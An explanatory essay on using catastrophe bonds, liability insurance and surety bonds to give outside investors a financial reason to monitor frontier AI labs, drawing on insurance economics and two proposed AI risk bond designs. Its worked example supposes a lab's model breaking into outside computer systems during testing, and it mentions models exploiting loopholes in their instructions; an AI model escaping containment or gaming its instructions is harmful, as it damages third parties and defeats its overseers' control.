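# Outside investors with money at stake as monitors of AI lab safety

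## Catastrophe bonds, liability insurance and surety bonds, and what a monitor needs

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, known as labs, test their own models for dangerous behaviour and mostly decide for themselves whether the results are good enough. Some economists and lawyers would also like an outside party to watch the labs, one that loses money if a lab's model causes a disaster. This risk-bearer might be an investor who buys a catastrophe bond, an insurer that covers the lab's liability, or a surety that guarantees the lab's obligations. Proponents hope that a party with its own money at stake will examine the lab before taking on the risk (screening), keep examining it while carrying the risk (monitoring), and raise its price or withdraw if it dislikes what it finds.

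The proposal is one of several that rely on market incentives. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, group insurance with auditing, procurement rules and investors' due diligence as ways to make a company's costs reflect its safety. Like most people who write on the subject, they do not think market forces alone can protect the public.

### Why look beyond the lab, the state and the paid auditor

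Labs know their own models best, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on them alone to check safety. People who work closely together stop questioning their shared assumptions. And the company that judges whether a model is safe to release is also racing to release it, which puts its safety staff under pressure to test less or sign off early. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds two problems that would affect even a conscientious lab. Safety research costs the lab that does it money but also helps rivals that read it. And a bad accident at one lab would damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power, so each lab is tempted to leave the safety work to others. Trout works for a start-up that sells insurance for AI risk and so has an interest in the conclusion, though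 the reasoning is ordinary economics.

Liability law should correct some of this, since a firm that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but the correction fails when the firm cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the term *judgment-proof* for parties who cannot pay in full what they legally owe. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives a simple example of how this affects incentives. A person with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but he can lose only the $100,000 he has, so his own expected loss is $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm.

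Whether a lab is in that position depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought most of the start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money. His figures date from mid-2025 and are now far too low, but every firm still has some level of harm beyond which others bear any further loss.

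Governments could do the checking instead, and they already do some of it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found faults that the labs then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the checking, because public agencies struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. They also want oversight spread across several institutions, with governments setting standards and punishing negligent auditors.

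That points to private auditors, who can have the skill. But an auditor that competes for a lab's business has a motive to please the lab, and Brundage and colleagues cite the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Outside evaluators of AI are in an even weaker position, because labs take part voluntarily and may not show their next model to an evaluator that annoys them. One remedy is for someone other than the lab to commission the audit. The paper calls insurers "natural principals" for the job, since an insurer profits from an accurate estimate of the risk and gains nothing from one that flatters the lab. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this argument rests on incentives and has little evidence behind it so far, and they don't recommend any one way of paying auditors.

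### One lab, $300 million of harm

Catastrophe bond investors, liability insurers and surety companies differ in when they pay, what they can lose and whether they can get it back. Suppose a lab's model breaks into outside computer systems during testing and does $300 million of damage to firms that were never the lab's customers. A court holds the lab liable for all of it. If the lab has the money and no cover, it pays the damages itself and its shareholders lose $300 million.

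Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money before anything has gone wrong. The lab is the bond's sponsor, the party that pays for protection. It sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a shell company with no other business, which sells $300 million of bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets such as US Treasury bills. Each year the lab pays the vehicle a premium, which goes to the investors along with the interest on the safe assets. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a commentary that proposes such bonds for labs, uses a guess of 2% a year for the expected loss (the average share of their money that investors should expect to lose) and adds four to six times that figure to compensate them for the uncertainty. The total is 10% to 14%, or $30 million to $42 million a year on a $300 million bond.

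Catastrophe bonds usually mature after three years, according to FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. If no disaster meets the bond's trigger by then, the investors get their principal back. If one does, the vehicle pays out the $300 million and the investors lose everything they put in. They can't reclaim it from the lab, because they were paid to accept this loss. As Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) explains, the vehicle also protects each side from the other's bankruptcy. It protects victims less, because the money goes to the sponsor. Unless the contract directs it onward, the victims of a bankrupt lab might have to claim it alongside the other creditors.

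Most sponsors are insurers that want protection against storms and earthquakes. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) describes a $100 million bond that paid investors 6.25% a year from November 2010 and put their principal at risk if the insurance industry's losses from American thunderstorms and tornadoes passed $825 million. Tornadoes were unusually destructive the following spring, and by the end of October 2011 the modelling firm responsible for calculating the losses had put them at $836.6 million, which would have cost investors $11.6 million. Four weeks later the firm reclassified one Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro", which raised its estimate to $954.6 million, and investors lost the whole $100 million.

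A trigger can be an industry-wide total, a measured event such as an earthquake's magnitude, or the sponsor's own losses. The last fits the $300 million case most simply, but payment takes two to three years on average, according to the Chicago Fed, compared with three months for the other types. Writing a trigger for an AI disaster is a hard problem in itself.

Investors in a tornado bond can study the weather and the contract, and the sponsor does not cause tornadoes. A lab's bond would cover harm that the lab itself might cause, and there is at least one precedent for this. In August 2018 the Californian utility PG&E obtained $200 million of cover against its liability for wildfires started by its own equipment. Artemis' *Cal Phoenix Re Ltd. (Series 2018-1)*, an entry in a trade publication's directory of deals, describes it as the first catastrophe bond to cover a company's liability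 to third parties outside the insurance business. The modelled expected loss was 1.01% a year. The sellers first suggested a return of 6% to 6.5% but had to raise it to 7.5%. The Camp Fire started that November, and state investigators later traced it to PG&E's transmission lines. Artemis expected the investors to lose everything, with their money going through a reinsurer and an insurer to PG&E.

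PG&E also carried ordinary liability insurance, which was far more expensive. Artemis gives an annual premium of $136.5 million for one insurer's share of the coverage. A liability insurer collects premiums from many customers, holds capital against bad years, and promises to pay if the policyholder is liable, but it doesn't set aside money for the particular risk. Suppose the lab has a policy with a limit of $300 million and a deductible of $20 million, the part of any loss it must bear itself. After the break-in, the insurer investigates and pays for the lab's lawyers. The insurer Chubb points out that this is worth having even when the policyholder wins. When the lab loses in court, it pays $20 million and the insurer pays $280 million. If the damage had come to $500 million, the lab would also have owed the extra $200 million.

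After paying a claim, the insurer cannot recover the money from the lab. FindLaw's *The Right of Subrogation by an Insurer Against Its Insured* states the general rule that an insurer may take over its customer's right to pursue an outside wrongdoer, such as a contractor who misconfigured the test, but may not recover from its own customer for the risk it covered. It can, however, refuse the claim if the lab broke the terms of the policy.

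Suretyship reverses that rule. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Surety Bonds* describes three parties: the principal, who owes a duty; the obligee, to whom it is owed; and the surety, usually an insurance company, which is responsible for the duty if the principal fails. Here the lab would be the principal, and the obligee might be a state agency acting for victims. A presentation by the insurance broker HUB International puts the usual fee at 0.5% to 2.5% of the bond's amount. On a $300 million bond, that would be $1.5 million to $7.5 million a year, although a surety might well charge more for a novel risk. The fee is low because the surety is lending its credit and does not expect to lose anything. It pays only if the lab fails to pay its victims, and it then demands the money back from the lab and, in many cases, from the owners' personal assets too. The insurer Travelers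 describes the same right to reimbursement under the agreement that the principal signs.

So a surety loses money only when the lab does harm and cannot repay. The table adds a version of the case in which the lab has only $100 million left and the surety collects all of it.

| Arrangement | Lab pays each year | Lab's loss from the disaster | Risk-bearer's loss | Victims' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
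| No cover, solvent lab | nothing | $300m | none | none |
| No cover, lab with $100m left | nothing | $100m | none | $200m |
| Catastrophe bond, solvent lab | $30m–$42m | none | $300m (investors) | none |
| Liability policy, solvent lab | a premium | $20m | $280m (insurer) | none |
| Surety bond, solvent lab | $1.5m–$7.5m | $300m | none | none |
| Surety bond, lab with $100m left | $1.5m–$7.5m | $100m | $200m (surety) | none |

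Catastrophe bonds and liability insurance create moral hazard, which surety bonds largely avoid. A lab that no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it, and the problem grows with the amount of cover. This is the standard objection to the whole idea, since a badly run scheme could make labs more careless than they were without it. Trout lists the usual defences: leave the customer some of the loss through a deductible, tie the premium to the customer's conduct, inspect, and refuse cover to firms that ignore safety standards. Most of these depend on the insurer knowing what the customer does, and Shavell shows that compulsory insurance generally weakens the incentive to take care where the insurer cannot observe it. A surety has less need of these defences because the lab must repay the surety for any loss it covers, but a surety confident that a rich lab could repay $300 million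 may take little interest in how the lab tests its models.

### How shareholders differ

A lab's shareholders are outside investors who already have a lot of money at stake and would lose some of it in a disaster, but they also profit when the lab gains by moving fast. Suppose that releasing a model three months early adds $1 billion to a lab's value and raises the yearly chance of the $300 million disaster from 2% to 4%. Shareholders without cover would want the early release, because they would gain $1 billion in exchange for $6 million a year in extra expected losses. Investors in the lab's catastrophe bond, who earn a fixed return, would bear those extra losses and get none of the gain. These numbers are invented, but they would have to change a great deal before the two groups agreed. Trout makes the same point about insurers, who "don't care which policyholder wins in a competition."

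A risk-bearer's position is mostly, but not purely, downside. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win market share. Bond investors can hedge, and AI Frontiers suggests they might do so by holding a lab's bond while betting against technology shares, which would probably fall in an AI disaster. That could make the bonds easier to sell, but an investor whose bet pays off in a disaster has little reason to help prevent one.

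A risk-bearer's possible loss is also capped. The investors in a $300 million bond lose $300 million whether the harm is $300 million or $30 billion. This matters because much of the worry about AI concerns tail risk, the risk of events that are very unlikely and enormously costly. Ordinary insurers are wary of such events because, according to AI Frontiers, there is no record of past losses from which to set a price, and a single disaster could exceed any one insurer's capital. A risk-bearer with a capped loss may still guard against extreme harm if the precautions that prevent a $300 million accident also prevent a $30 billion one, but it has no financial reason to pay for precautions that help only with the larger accident.

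### What a monitor needs

A useful monitor needs a reason to look, access to the relevant information, the skill to judge it, and influence over what the lab does next. Having money at stake is not enough by itself. The usual monitors each tend to lack at least one of these requirements. A lab's own safety team has access and skill, but the people who want to ship the product can overrule it. A government institute may have the skill and a public duty to look, but see only what the lab agrees to show. An auditor paid by the lab has a reason to look, but also an incentive not to look too closely.

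A risk-bearer has a reason to monitor because it could lose money, provided that it has not hedged the loss and that monitoring costs less than it is likely to save. A formal theory underlies these conditions. They also apply differently to one insurer with $280 million at stake than to fifty funds with $6 million each, because each fund would prefer that another do the monitoring.

Access means the right and the practical ability to examine models, test results, incident records and procedures, and to interview staff. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only query a model and read its answers, much as any customer can. Few saw the inside of a model, and fewer saw the inside of the organisation, such as how it handles internal use of its models or who can stop a release. An insurer or investor has bargaining power that a volunteer evaluator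 lacks, because it could make deeper access a condition of the deal.

People who can evaluate AI models are much harder to find than boiler inspectors, but a risk-bearer can hire them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the most capable models. An insurer that wanted to examine several labs closely would be competing with the labs for those people.

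Investors and insurers can influence a lab through price, contract terms and refusal, but how long their influence lasts depends on the instrument. Investors in a bond with a fixed return for three years have influence mainly when the bond is sold, while an insurer that renews its policy every year can make new demands at each renewal. All of this influence depends on the lab wanting cover. A lab that is rich enough, and has no legal duty to buy cover, can decline the inspection and carry the risk itself, often through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already insure themselves this way.

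## Theory: when does bearing a risk make it worth checking?

Checking a lab costs money, and a risk-bearer has reason to pay only if the check saves it more than it costs. Call the total sum at stake S and one holder's share of it a. If the holder's monitoring lowers the yearly chance of loss by Δp and costs c a year, the holder gains when

a × S × Δp > c

Suppose investors hold a $500 million catastrophe bond and lose all of it if a lab's model causes a disaster, which has a 2% chance of happening in any year. A good monitor could reduce that chance to 1.5%. The investors' combined expected loss would then fall by $2.5 million a year, from $10 million to $7.5 million. If the monitor costs $1 million a year, an investor who owned the whole bond would hire one, but an investor who owned 5% of it would not, because their share of the gain would be only $125,000 a year.

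These numbers are invented, but the formula gives a rough test for real cases. The smallest stake that justifies monitoring is the cost of monitoring divided by the reduction in risk, or $200 million in this example. Similarly, people in the insurance business told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

The reduction in risk is the hardest term to estimate. An investor who cannot see inside the lab, or cannot get it to change anything, does not reduce the risk, so the size of the stake makes no difference to whether checking is worthwhile.

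Now suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion. Lowering its chance by half a percentage point is worth $500 million a year to society, 200 times the bondholders' gain of $2.5 million. So even a sole owner of the bonds would do too little monitoring. It would turn down a monitor that cost $3 million, because that is more than it would gain, even though society would gain far more.

### Twenty investors and one monitor

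Twenty investors with 5% each would all profit from splitting the cost of the $1 million monitor, since each would pay $50,000 to gain $125,000. But once the monitor is hired, each gains the $125,000 whether or not it contributed, so each would rather free-ride and let the others pay. If each hired its own monitor, they would together spend $20 million to save $2.5 million.

Diamond (1984) argued in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* that banks exist partly to solve this problem. A simplified version, Diamond (1996), *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, describes a borrower who needs $1 million from 10,000 lenders with $100 each. The project will bring in either $1.4 million or, one time in five, $1 million. Only the borrower can see which, so he can claim it earned $1 million and keep the difference. Lenders who don't monitor can protect themselves only by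 shutting the business down whenever he pays too little. That destroys $1 million one time in five, an average loss of $200,000. Monitoring would avoid this loss and costs $200, but no lender would spend $200 to protect $100. If all 10,000 monitored, they would spend $2 million, twice the amount borrowed.

The lenders do better to appoint one monitor, provided that they can keep it honest. Diamond's condition is

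K + D ≤ min[waste avoided, m × K]

where K is the cost of monitoring once, m is the number of lenders and D is the cost of making sure that the monitor does its job. In the example the lenders could spend up to $199,800 on D and still come out ahead.

The difficulty lies in D, because the lenders can't see whether the monitor has monitored. In his Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, Diamond (2022) imagines the banker and the borrower agreeing to report a bad year and share the proceeds. His remedy is for the banker to promise the depositors a fixed sum, keep whatever is left over, and lose everything if the bank falls short. A banker who neglects the loans will then collect too little to pay the depositors. The banker monitors as long as the leftover is worth more than the cost of monitoring, the same comparison the bond investors faced.

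This works well only if the bank makes many loans that don't all go bad together. A bank with a single borrower may fail through bad luck however hard its staff work, so its failure is weak evidence that they worked badly, and the threat of failure is an inefficient way to motivate them. With thousands of unrelated loans, the luck averages out. Diamond points to the mortgage crisis of 2008–09 as a case where the luck didn't average out, because falling house prices made borrowers default at the same time. An insurer of AI labs would have only a handful of customers, who build similar systems by similar methods, and one flaw might affect them all. The insurer could spread its risk by also covering hurricanes, but it would learn nothing about AI from doing so.

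The theory extends to catastrophes through reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. Lewis (2010), in *Reinsurers as financial intermediaries in the market for catastrophic risk*, asked why insurers take their storm and earthquake risk to reinsurers when capital markets are much larger. According to 2008 figures, the 40 largest reinsurance groups had reserves of about $311 billion, compared with $13.6 billion in catastrophe bonds. Part of his answer is moral hazard. An insurer that has passed on its losses has less reason to turn away bad customers or check claims carefully after a storm, and a reinsurer can monitor it more easily than scattered investors can. Lewis argues that the reinsurer has to put up its own capital and cannot just charge a fee for monitoring on behalf of other investors. Reinsurers often repackage the risk afterwards and sell it as catastrophe bonds.

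A lab's cover could work the same way, with one insurer keeping part of the risk, selling the rest to investors and monitoring the lab. With the numbers above, an insurer that kept 5% of the $500 million would, like the 5% bondholder, have too little at stake to pay for the $1 million monitor. It would have to keep more than $200 million for the monitor to be worth paying for.

Diamond also shows that new borrowers have to go to banks, which monitor them, while borrowers with a long record of repayment can sell bonds to investors who don't, because these borrowers have a reputation to lose. A lab probably couldn't earn such a reputation. A lab with a 2% yearly chance of disaster has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a lab twice as dangerous still has a 66% chance. Investors would therefore learn very little from a clean decade about which kind of lab they were dealing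 with.

### Harm above the limit

A single insurer with a large policy avoids the free-rider problem but still stands to lose less than society does. Weil (2026), a law professor who wants to require labs to buy liability insurance, concedes this in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. He expects competition to make insurers judge ordinary risks accurately, but accepts that they would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor" for extreme and very unlikely catastrophes.

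That is only a slight exaggeration. If a $100 billion catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, removing the danger would be worth $10 million a year to society but only $50,000 to an insurer with a policy limit of $500 million. That is less than one specialist's salary. A higher limit helps until claims exceed the insurer's capital. Beyond that point the insurer is itself judgment-proof, because no contract can make it pay money it does not have.

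Weil relies on the overlap between precautions against smaller and larger accidents, such as security against model theft, containment during testing and close monitoring of AI agents. His example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He attributes the breach to weakened safeguards and failed containment, and he thinks the worst scenarios would involve the same failures.

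The argument is plausible for the precautions he lists, but one incident can't show how far it extends. It also doesn't change how much precaution an insurer will require. An insurer that insists on better containment will stop when the next improvement costs more than it saves on a $500 million policy, even if it would be cheap protection against a $100 billion loss.

The 200-fold gap may overstate the problem. Trout points out that an insurer works harder on a risk that could bankrupt it, and more so because regulators step in as its capital runs down. His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also suggests that beyond some point a larger potential liability does not make a company more careful. He thinks that raising a liability cap far above $200 billion would mainly lead labs to do less. If he is right, an insurer need not bear the full loss from a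 catastrophe to want nearly all the worthwhile precautions. But he thinks commercial insurers could cover at most about a tenth of that $200 billion for one company, so this is little reassurance in practice.

### Avoiding a bad risk and reducing it

A risk-bearer can gain by making a lab safer. It can also gain by finding out which labs to avoid, and that is often easier.

Suppose half of all labs have a 1% yearly chance of disaster, half have a 3% chance, and outsiders can't tell them apart. An insurer offering $500 million of cover would have to charge every lab $10 million a year, the average expected loss, before any profit. A dangerous lab would cost it $15 million a year in expected losses. If the insurer could identify and refuse the dangerous labs, it would avoid a $5 million loss on half of its applicants, or $2.5 million on average. This happens to be the amount the monitor saved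 the bondholders, but here no disaster has become less likely, because the dangerous lab finds a less careful insurer or goes without cover. Screening makes the world safer only if the lab improves to get a better price, or if the law forbids it to operate uncovered.

Risk-bearers will nevertheless find screening labs more attractive than trying to make them safer. An investor can screen labs simply by declining to invest, while making a lab safer requires influence over it. Screening is also less open to free-riding. An investor who has done the research can buy the safe lab's bonds and leave the others to competing investors, whereas making a lab safer benefits all its bondholders equally. Left to themselves, risk-bearers will probably put more effort into choosing labs than into improving them.

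Monitoring can both help an insurer sort its customers by risk and make those customers safer. Trout cites a study of American car insurance by Jin and Vasserman, in which drivers could let the insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who signed up then became 30% safer still. However, an inexpensive device can track driving, and no comparable device exists for a lab.

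### When the insurer cannot see how careful the lab is

What insurance does to a firm's behaviour depends on what the insurer can see, and Shavell works out both cases. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, h the harm and y the firm's assets. Society wants the firm to choose x so as to minimise

x + p(x) × h

but an uninsured firm that cannot pay for all the harm minimises

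x + p(x) × y

because its assets are all it can lose. The smaller y is, the less it spends. In his 1986 paper Shavell shows that a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all, at least under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, since a firm can then escape liability altogether by taking the care that the law requires.

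Such a firm won't solve the problem by buying insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 might owe $100,000. If he insured himself in full, 70% of the premium would go toward covering the $70,000 he could never have paid anyway. The insurance would protect his victims more than him, and below a certain level of assets even a cautious person will decline it. A lab facing liability far beyond its means would be in the same position, which is why most proposals to use insurers as monitors of extreme risk involve compulsory insurance.

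Compulsory insurance gives a firm the incentive to take care that liability was supposed to give, if the insurer can see how much care the firm takes and sets the premium accordingly. A firm that must carry enough cover to bring its assets and insurance to a total of z will minimise x + p(x) × z, because each improvement in safety lowers its premium. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 in assets can reduce the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point. Without insurance, that reduction is worth $100 to him. With $500,000 of cover and an insurer that can see how much care he takes, he saves $500 in premium alone.

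If the insurer can't see how much care a firm takes, the premium doesn't depend on it, and insurance weakens the firm's incentive to be careful (moral hazard). Someone with $200,000 who might owe $100,000 has the full $100,000 at stake without insurance, but only $20,000 with $80,000 of cover. Shavell also identifies a less familiar effect on firms that an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance. If the same person might owe $1 million, he would lose everything either way, but after paying a $30,000 premium he has only $170,000 left to lose, so he takes less care.

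A small change in how much a firm has to lose can change whether it takes care. In another of Shavell's examples, a firm with assets of 50 can spend 2.49 on care to lower the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, the firm spends the money because care reduces its expected losses by 2.5, slightly more than the cost. But paying an insurance premium above 0.2 would leave it with less than 49.8 to lose, so care would save it less than 2.49 and no longer be worth the cost.

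Even insurers that don't observe a firm's care do some good, because a premium makes the firm pay for the average risk of its business, which may then close if it isn't worth that risk. Whether this outweighs the loss of care depends on the circumstances. Shavell finds that it can be better to require firms to own a minimum amount of assets instead, which keeps out those with little to lose and doesn't make the rest less careful. His model assumes that a firm's care affects how likely an accident is. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume instead that care affects how much harm the accident does, and they reach different conclusions about policy, including that it can even be best to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity altogether. A lab's precautions affect both likelihood and harm, since containment makes an accident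 less likely and a quick shutdown limits the damage.

The kind of care involved also matters. In 1986 Shavell distinguished safety equipment, which an insurer can easily verify, from behaviour, which it often can't. His example was a nuclear plant whose insurer cannot tell how well the operators are trained. Similarly, an AI lab's insurer could more easily confirm that the lab owns a containment system than find out whether staff switch it off when they are in a hurry.

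Shavell assumes that insurers either can observe care at no cost or cannot observe it at all. In reality they have to pay to observe it, so whether they do depends on how the cost of monitoring compares with their stake. An insurer with $500 million at risk may pay for monitoring and so reach Shavell's good case, where insurers can observe care. One with $20 million at risk probably won't, and its policy may leave the lab less careful than it would be without insurance.

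### Contracts that make checking unnecessary

Investors in some catastrophe bonds don't need to examine the sponsor at all. *Catastrophe Bonds and Reinsurance* (Finken and Laux, 2009) argues that this is an advantage, and a working paper, *ART versus reinsurance* (Brandts and Laux, 2005), gives the mathematics for the same argument.

In the paper's model, an insurer buys reinsurance against a possible catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 million, and half of insurers are safe, with a 1% chance of it, while the other half are risky, with a 3% chance. The fair premiums are then $1 million and $3 million. After a year, the current reinsurer knows which type its customer is, but rival reinsurers do not. If a rival offers everyone the average price of $2 million, the current reinsurer matches the offer for its safe customers and lets the risky ones go. The rival gets only risky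 customers and loses $1 million on each, on average. Rivals therefore bid cautiously, which allows the current reinsurer to overcharge. With these numbers, the paper's formula gives an average premium of about $2.3 million for safe insurers, more than twice the fair price.

A catastrophe bond with a parametric trigger, such as an earthquake above a certain magnitude, avoids this problem. The earthquake is equally likely whichever insurer sponsors the bond, so investors can price the bond without knowing anything about the sponsor's customers. Finken and Laux call such a trigger "information-insensitive". Its drawback is basis risk, the gap between what the bond pays and what the sponsor loses. A moderate earthquake under a badly built town could ruin the insurer without triggering a payment. If that risk costs the safe insurer the equivalent of $500,000 a year, the insurer will pay up to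 $1.5 million for ordinary reinsurance and switch to the bond if the price goes any higher. This option forces the current reinsurer to lower its price to keep the customer, so nobody in the model ever issues the bond.

If nothing about the sponsor affects the chance of a payout, investors gain nothing by learning about the sponsor. This is convenient for investors in earthquake risk, but it would be a defect in a scheme meant to get labs monitored.

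Parametric triggers do have a safety advantage, because they preserve the sponsor's own incentive to limit losses. An insurer that collects the same sum however many claims it pays still wants to keep claims down, while one that can pass on its actual losses has less reason to. Brandts and Laux describe this as the usual trade-off in the field between moral hazard, which comes from tying the trigger to the sponsor's own losses, and basis risk, which comes from tying it to something else.

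The trade-off is more awkward for a lab than for an insurer. Suppose a bond pays when AI accidents across the whole industry cost more than $1 billion in a year. A lab that caused $300 million of damage would get nothing if the industry total stayed below $1 billion, and might collect in another year because of a rival's accident. The bond would hardly weaken the lab's caution, but investors would study the industry as a whole and have little reason to examine any one lab. A bond that covered the lab's own liability would give investors a strong reason to examine the lab, but it would also relieve the lab of the loss. The lab would then have less reason to be careful, which makes monitoring by investors more important. Anyone who designs a bond for AI risk has to decide how much of the lab's caution to give up for closer monitoring.

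### When insurance does more good than harm

Insurance has what Trout's 2025 paper calls a net regulatory effect if insurers' efforts to prevent losses more than make up for the moral hazard that insurance creates, so that there is less harm than there would have been without it. Suppose an uninsured lab has a 2% yearly chance of disaster, and that once insured it relaxes until the chance is 2.4%. Inspections by the insurer that cut this by 0.5 percentage points would bring it to 1.9%, slightly lower than without insurance, but inspections that cut it by only 0.2 points would leave it at 2.2%, higher than without insurance.

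Trout argues that insurers can only do good if something has already made the firm too careless. For example, the firm may be judgment-proof, expect the government to pay for a disaster, or simply be overconfident, which he considers common among founders of technology start-ups. He also suspects a "winner's curse", in which the lab that builds the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers can do more about accidents that hurt strangers than about those that hurt customers, because customers can take their business elsewhere. Shavell argues that insurance requirements even tend to do harm when the victims are the firm's own customers. If this is right, insurers have a lot to correct at AI labs, particularly carelessness about catastrophes.

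Whether they would correct it depends on several conditions, and labs meet only some of them. Insurers put more effort into monitoring a few large companies than thousands of small customers, because each inspection protects more money. They are also better at preventing large, rare accidents than small, frequent ones. In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, cover for routine pollution had a weak effect or made matters worse, while cover for catastrophic spills and leaks seems to have reduced harm. Labs are few, large and capable of doing enormous damage, so in these respects they are good candidates for monitoring by insurers.

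In other respects insurers are poor monitors. They struggle when a technology changes quickly, when criminals cause the damage or when claims arrive decades after the mistake, as they did with asbestos. All of these could apply to AI. The law also matters, because an insurer wants to reduce what it pays, which doesn't always mean reducing harm. If lawyers are cheaper than precautions, it may help its customer avoid blame instead, and Trout notes that some cyber insurers have done this by hiring lawyers who bury damaging findings. He therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to argue about. Shavell's work suggests a drawback, since a negligence rule gives a firm with few assets a stronger reason to be careful.

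The type of insurer matters too. Trout finds that most of the well-known successes involve mutuals, whose customers own the company and so share in the savings from preventing accidents. Specialised insurers also do well. Competition can push insurers to work harder, but if one pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price. An insurer without competitors keeps more of the benefit, but under a negligence rule it might prefer not to fund research that raises the standard of care its customers have to meet.

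Trout does not estimate these amounts, so we can't tell from his account whether the total for AI labs would be positive. In 2024 he argued that the usual obstacles to loss prevention would be absent for AI catastrophes, because insurers would have to pool their capital and so would not compete, but a year later he expected insurers left to themselves to avoid the risk. When insurers enter a new market, they like to sell small policies with many exclusions and use the claims to learn how to price the risk. They can't do that with rare catastrophes, so they usually withdraw, as most did from terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001. Small policies don't justify much monitoring, and insurers are reluctant to sell large ones for a risk this new, which is why Trout wants the law to require them.

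## Two designs for AI risk bonds, worked through

Two published proposals would apply catastrophe bonds to AI labs. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil made one in January 2026, in the AI Frontiers commentary that put the price of such a bond at 10% to 14% a year. Weil is the law professor who has since argued for compulsory liability insurance. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that quantifies AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers author page, *Daniel Reti*, so he could gain business if investors wanted labs scored. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) makes the other proposal and supports it with a mathematical model of what investors would charge.

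Both designs are meant to make labs safer by leading investors to demand a higher return from dangerous ones. Reti and Weil are thinking of events like an AI-run cyberattack that damages the power grid, while Papyshev and colleagues want to cover the misbehaviour of today's systems, such as a program that exploits a loophole in its instructions or a chatbot that keeps giving confident false answers.

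### A coupon tied to a safety score

Reti and Weil keep the usual special-purpose vehicle and collateral but split the lab's annual payment to investors, the coupon, into a base rate and a surcharge. The surcharge depends on the lab's score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent, standardised assessment of its safety practices that would work much like a credit rating. Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium or standards body could build the index from the work of organisations that already test AI models. To get a score, labs would have to publish measures of their risk and submit to outside audits.

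Linking a bond's price to safety has some precedent. *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025) describes a $600 million North Carolina bond that was the first, after several failed attempts, to reward work done before a disaster to reduce the damage. Insurers can estimate what such work is worth from decades of storm losses, but no comparable record exists for AI labs.

Reti and Weil get their 10% to 14% coupon by guessing a 2% expected loss and adding four to six times that amount. They think each of five labs (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) might pay about $10 million a year, since labs already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. That $50 million total would pay a 14% coupon on $357 million or a 10% coupon on $500 million, so they estimate $350 million to $500 million in collateral. They think the market could grow to $3 billion to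 $5 billion within years, especially if governments made cover compulsory.

This formula counts the expected loss one more time than the market does. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* defines a bond's multiple as the spread investors receive divided by the expected loss, so a multiple of four to six would mean 8% to 12%. By that definition, Reti and Weil propose a multiple of five to seven. Ordinary catastrophe bonds pay much less. At the end of June 2026, they had an average coupon of 7.12% and an average expected loss of 2.31%, a multiple of about three, according to figures from the fund manager Euler ILS Partners that Artemis reported. But PG&E's wildfire bond, the closest precedent for a lab's bond, had a multiple of more than seven, so 10% to 14% may well be about right.

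The cover is small. Even $500 million is less than 1% of the $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds and related securities that Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* counted as outstanding in November 2026. Split equally, the cover would give each lab $71 million to $100 million, at most a third of what the lab in the $300 million break-in would need. If the labs shared the cover instead, one lab's disaster could use up cover that the other four had been paying for.

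### How much would a bad score cost?

Reti and Weil don't give a size for the surcharge, but their price range gives a rough idea of it. If the safest lab paid 10% and the most dangerous paid 14%, the difference on a $100 million bond would be $4 million a year. According to a press report cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in June 2026, which is about $4 million every 45 minutes.

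The bond would have to be very large for the surcharge to matter to the lab. A four-point surcharge would cost 1% of Anthropic's revenue only if the bond were almost $12 billion, more than a sixth of the catastrophe bond market. Even if the AI bond market reached $5 billion and five labs divided it equally, each would pay only $40 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

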